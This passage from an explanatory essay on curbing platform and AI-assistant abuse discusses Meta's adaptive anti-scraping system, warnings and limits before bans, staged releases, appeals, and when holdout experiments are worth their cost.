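The difference comes largely from the rules that the system replaced. Instagram had disabled accounts that scored above a threshold and done nothing about the rest. Facebook's rules also used an account's age, its history and other signs of abuse, and sent some owners through a check for hacked accounts instead of disabling their accounts. Wilson and colleagues had also put less work into adapting the system to Facebook. On Instagram, it could also respond with a warning, a code sent by text message or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated programs).

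The 59% is therefore the gain over a crude rule, and a company that already responds thoughtfully should expect something closer to Facebook's result.

Wilson and colleagues report no negative impact on users, but their measurements could easily miss one. At 90% precision, up to a tenth of the accounts belonged to innocent people. The activity figures are averages over all accounts, including the scrapers', so if a tenth of the users were innocent and each lost a tenth of their active days, the average would fall by only about 1%. They acknowledge a similar problem with "power users", honest people whose heavy use looks automated. There are so few of them that wrongly penalizing them hardly changes the overall harm to users.

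Exploration helped when scrapers adapted. A new warning on Instagram reduced scraping by 15%, and the system chose it 13% of the time. A month later, that share had fallen to 4% because some scrapers had learned to get around the warning. In another case, a bug left some people stuck in an identity check that required a photo of their face. The system stopped using the check within two days, without instructions from an engineer.

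Shops have a similar middle option. With Appriss Retail's product, they can approve a frequent returner's refund and still give the customer a warning. This is the vendor's own account, and it doesn't establish that warned customers return less. Meta's evidence is stronger because it used random assignment. A shop could do the same by warning a random half of its frequent returners and comparing their later returns with the other half's.

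### Releasing an AI feature in stages

OpenAI first released GPT-3 and its InstructGPT models as private betas to a small group of users. It tested long-form writing with a few customers before allowing it more widely, and set quotas and limits on how fast customers could send requests. These rate limits also helped customers control their spending.

Rare abuse is unlikely to show up in a small release. Suppose one user in 10,000 would harass somebody with the message-sending assistant. A beta with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of including no harassers. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the company would need about 30,000 users, and it would still have to recognize the harassment. Invited testers probably also behave better than the public.

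A beta is much better at revealing the burden on honest users, because there are many of them from the first day. The company could learn how many people reach the limit of five unanswered messages and what they were trying to do. It could then raise the limit for invoices, or remove it for people whose contacts usually reply, before a million users encounter it.

### Warnings and limits before bans

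Friction, which means slowing or questioning users without blocking them, reduces the harm from a detector's mistakes. In the earlier example of a million accounts, the detector flagged 90 abusers and 9,999 innocent users. Banning everyone it flagged would be indefensible, but a warning that takes ten seconds to read would delay each innocent user by only that long, or about 28 hours across all of them.

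This burden can add up and fall unevenly. A freelancer who chases late invoices every week would see the same warning every week, while most users would never see it. Friction can also drive people away, and a determined harasser will click past a warning. For harassment, the limit on unanswered messages should work better, because it removes the easy repetition that the assistant added.

Companies can address part of the objection by measuring the harm separately for the people affected. Meta did this when it saw signs that its system was too harsh on people using Instagram through a phone's web browser. It added their activity as a separate factor for the system to weigh. Between the week before the change and a week just after it, these users' active days rose by 68%, and scraping fell by 12%. Meta did not run a controlled experiment because it considered the problem too urgent, so other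 causes may explain part of these results.

Appeals help with mistakes that don't show up in averages. A user who has lost access to an assistant should be able to reach a person who can read the messages and ask for context. For example, a dating agency mistaken for a romance scam could show that it is registered and has real clients.

As with WhatsApp's bans, the number of appeals can understate a company's mistakes. In Meta's experiment, fewer than three users in 1,000 filed a bug report over two weeks, although up to 100 in 1,000 may have been innocent. So a provider should also review a random sample of the people it has warned or limited, including those who never complained.

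### When a holdout group is worth its cost

An AI provider could test a new protection by withholding it from some users, as Instagram did with its well-being features. Commonwealth Bank did not test its warning letters this way.

Suppose recipients complain about one in 1,000 users of the message-sending assistant each month, and the provider expects the limit on unanswered messages to halve that. The provider would need about 47,000 users with the limit and 47,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recipients would complain about roughly 47 of the users without the limit, and the limit would have prevented about half of those cases. When the harm is unwanted sales messages, it is reasonable to accept those extra cases to learn whether a rule that affects millions of people does any good.

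For threats of violence, it isn't reasonable. Consent is also a problem. Meta didn't ask the people in its experiments for direct consent. Instead, its own reviewers approved the experiments, judging that the terms of service those people had accepted were transparent enough about how Meta might use their data. That reasoning doesn't cover a woman who receives threats through somebody else's assistant, because she hasn't accepted any terms.

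A holdout would usually fail even as an experiment for the gravest harms, because they are so rare. If one user in ten million sought help with a weapon, the provider would need about 470 million people in each group to detect that a protection had halved that rate. The provider would do better to have its own staff test such a protection by posing as dangerous users.

Threats to a former partner are common enough to study but too serious to ignore. A provider can give everyone some protection and compare two versions of it, as Meta did by leaving its control group under the older rules. If the provider can't introduce a protection everywhere at once, it can choose at random who gets it first and compare the groups until everyone has it. A system that learns by trying different responses could either strictly limit or suspend an account that sends threats, but it should always do at least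 one of these.
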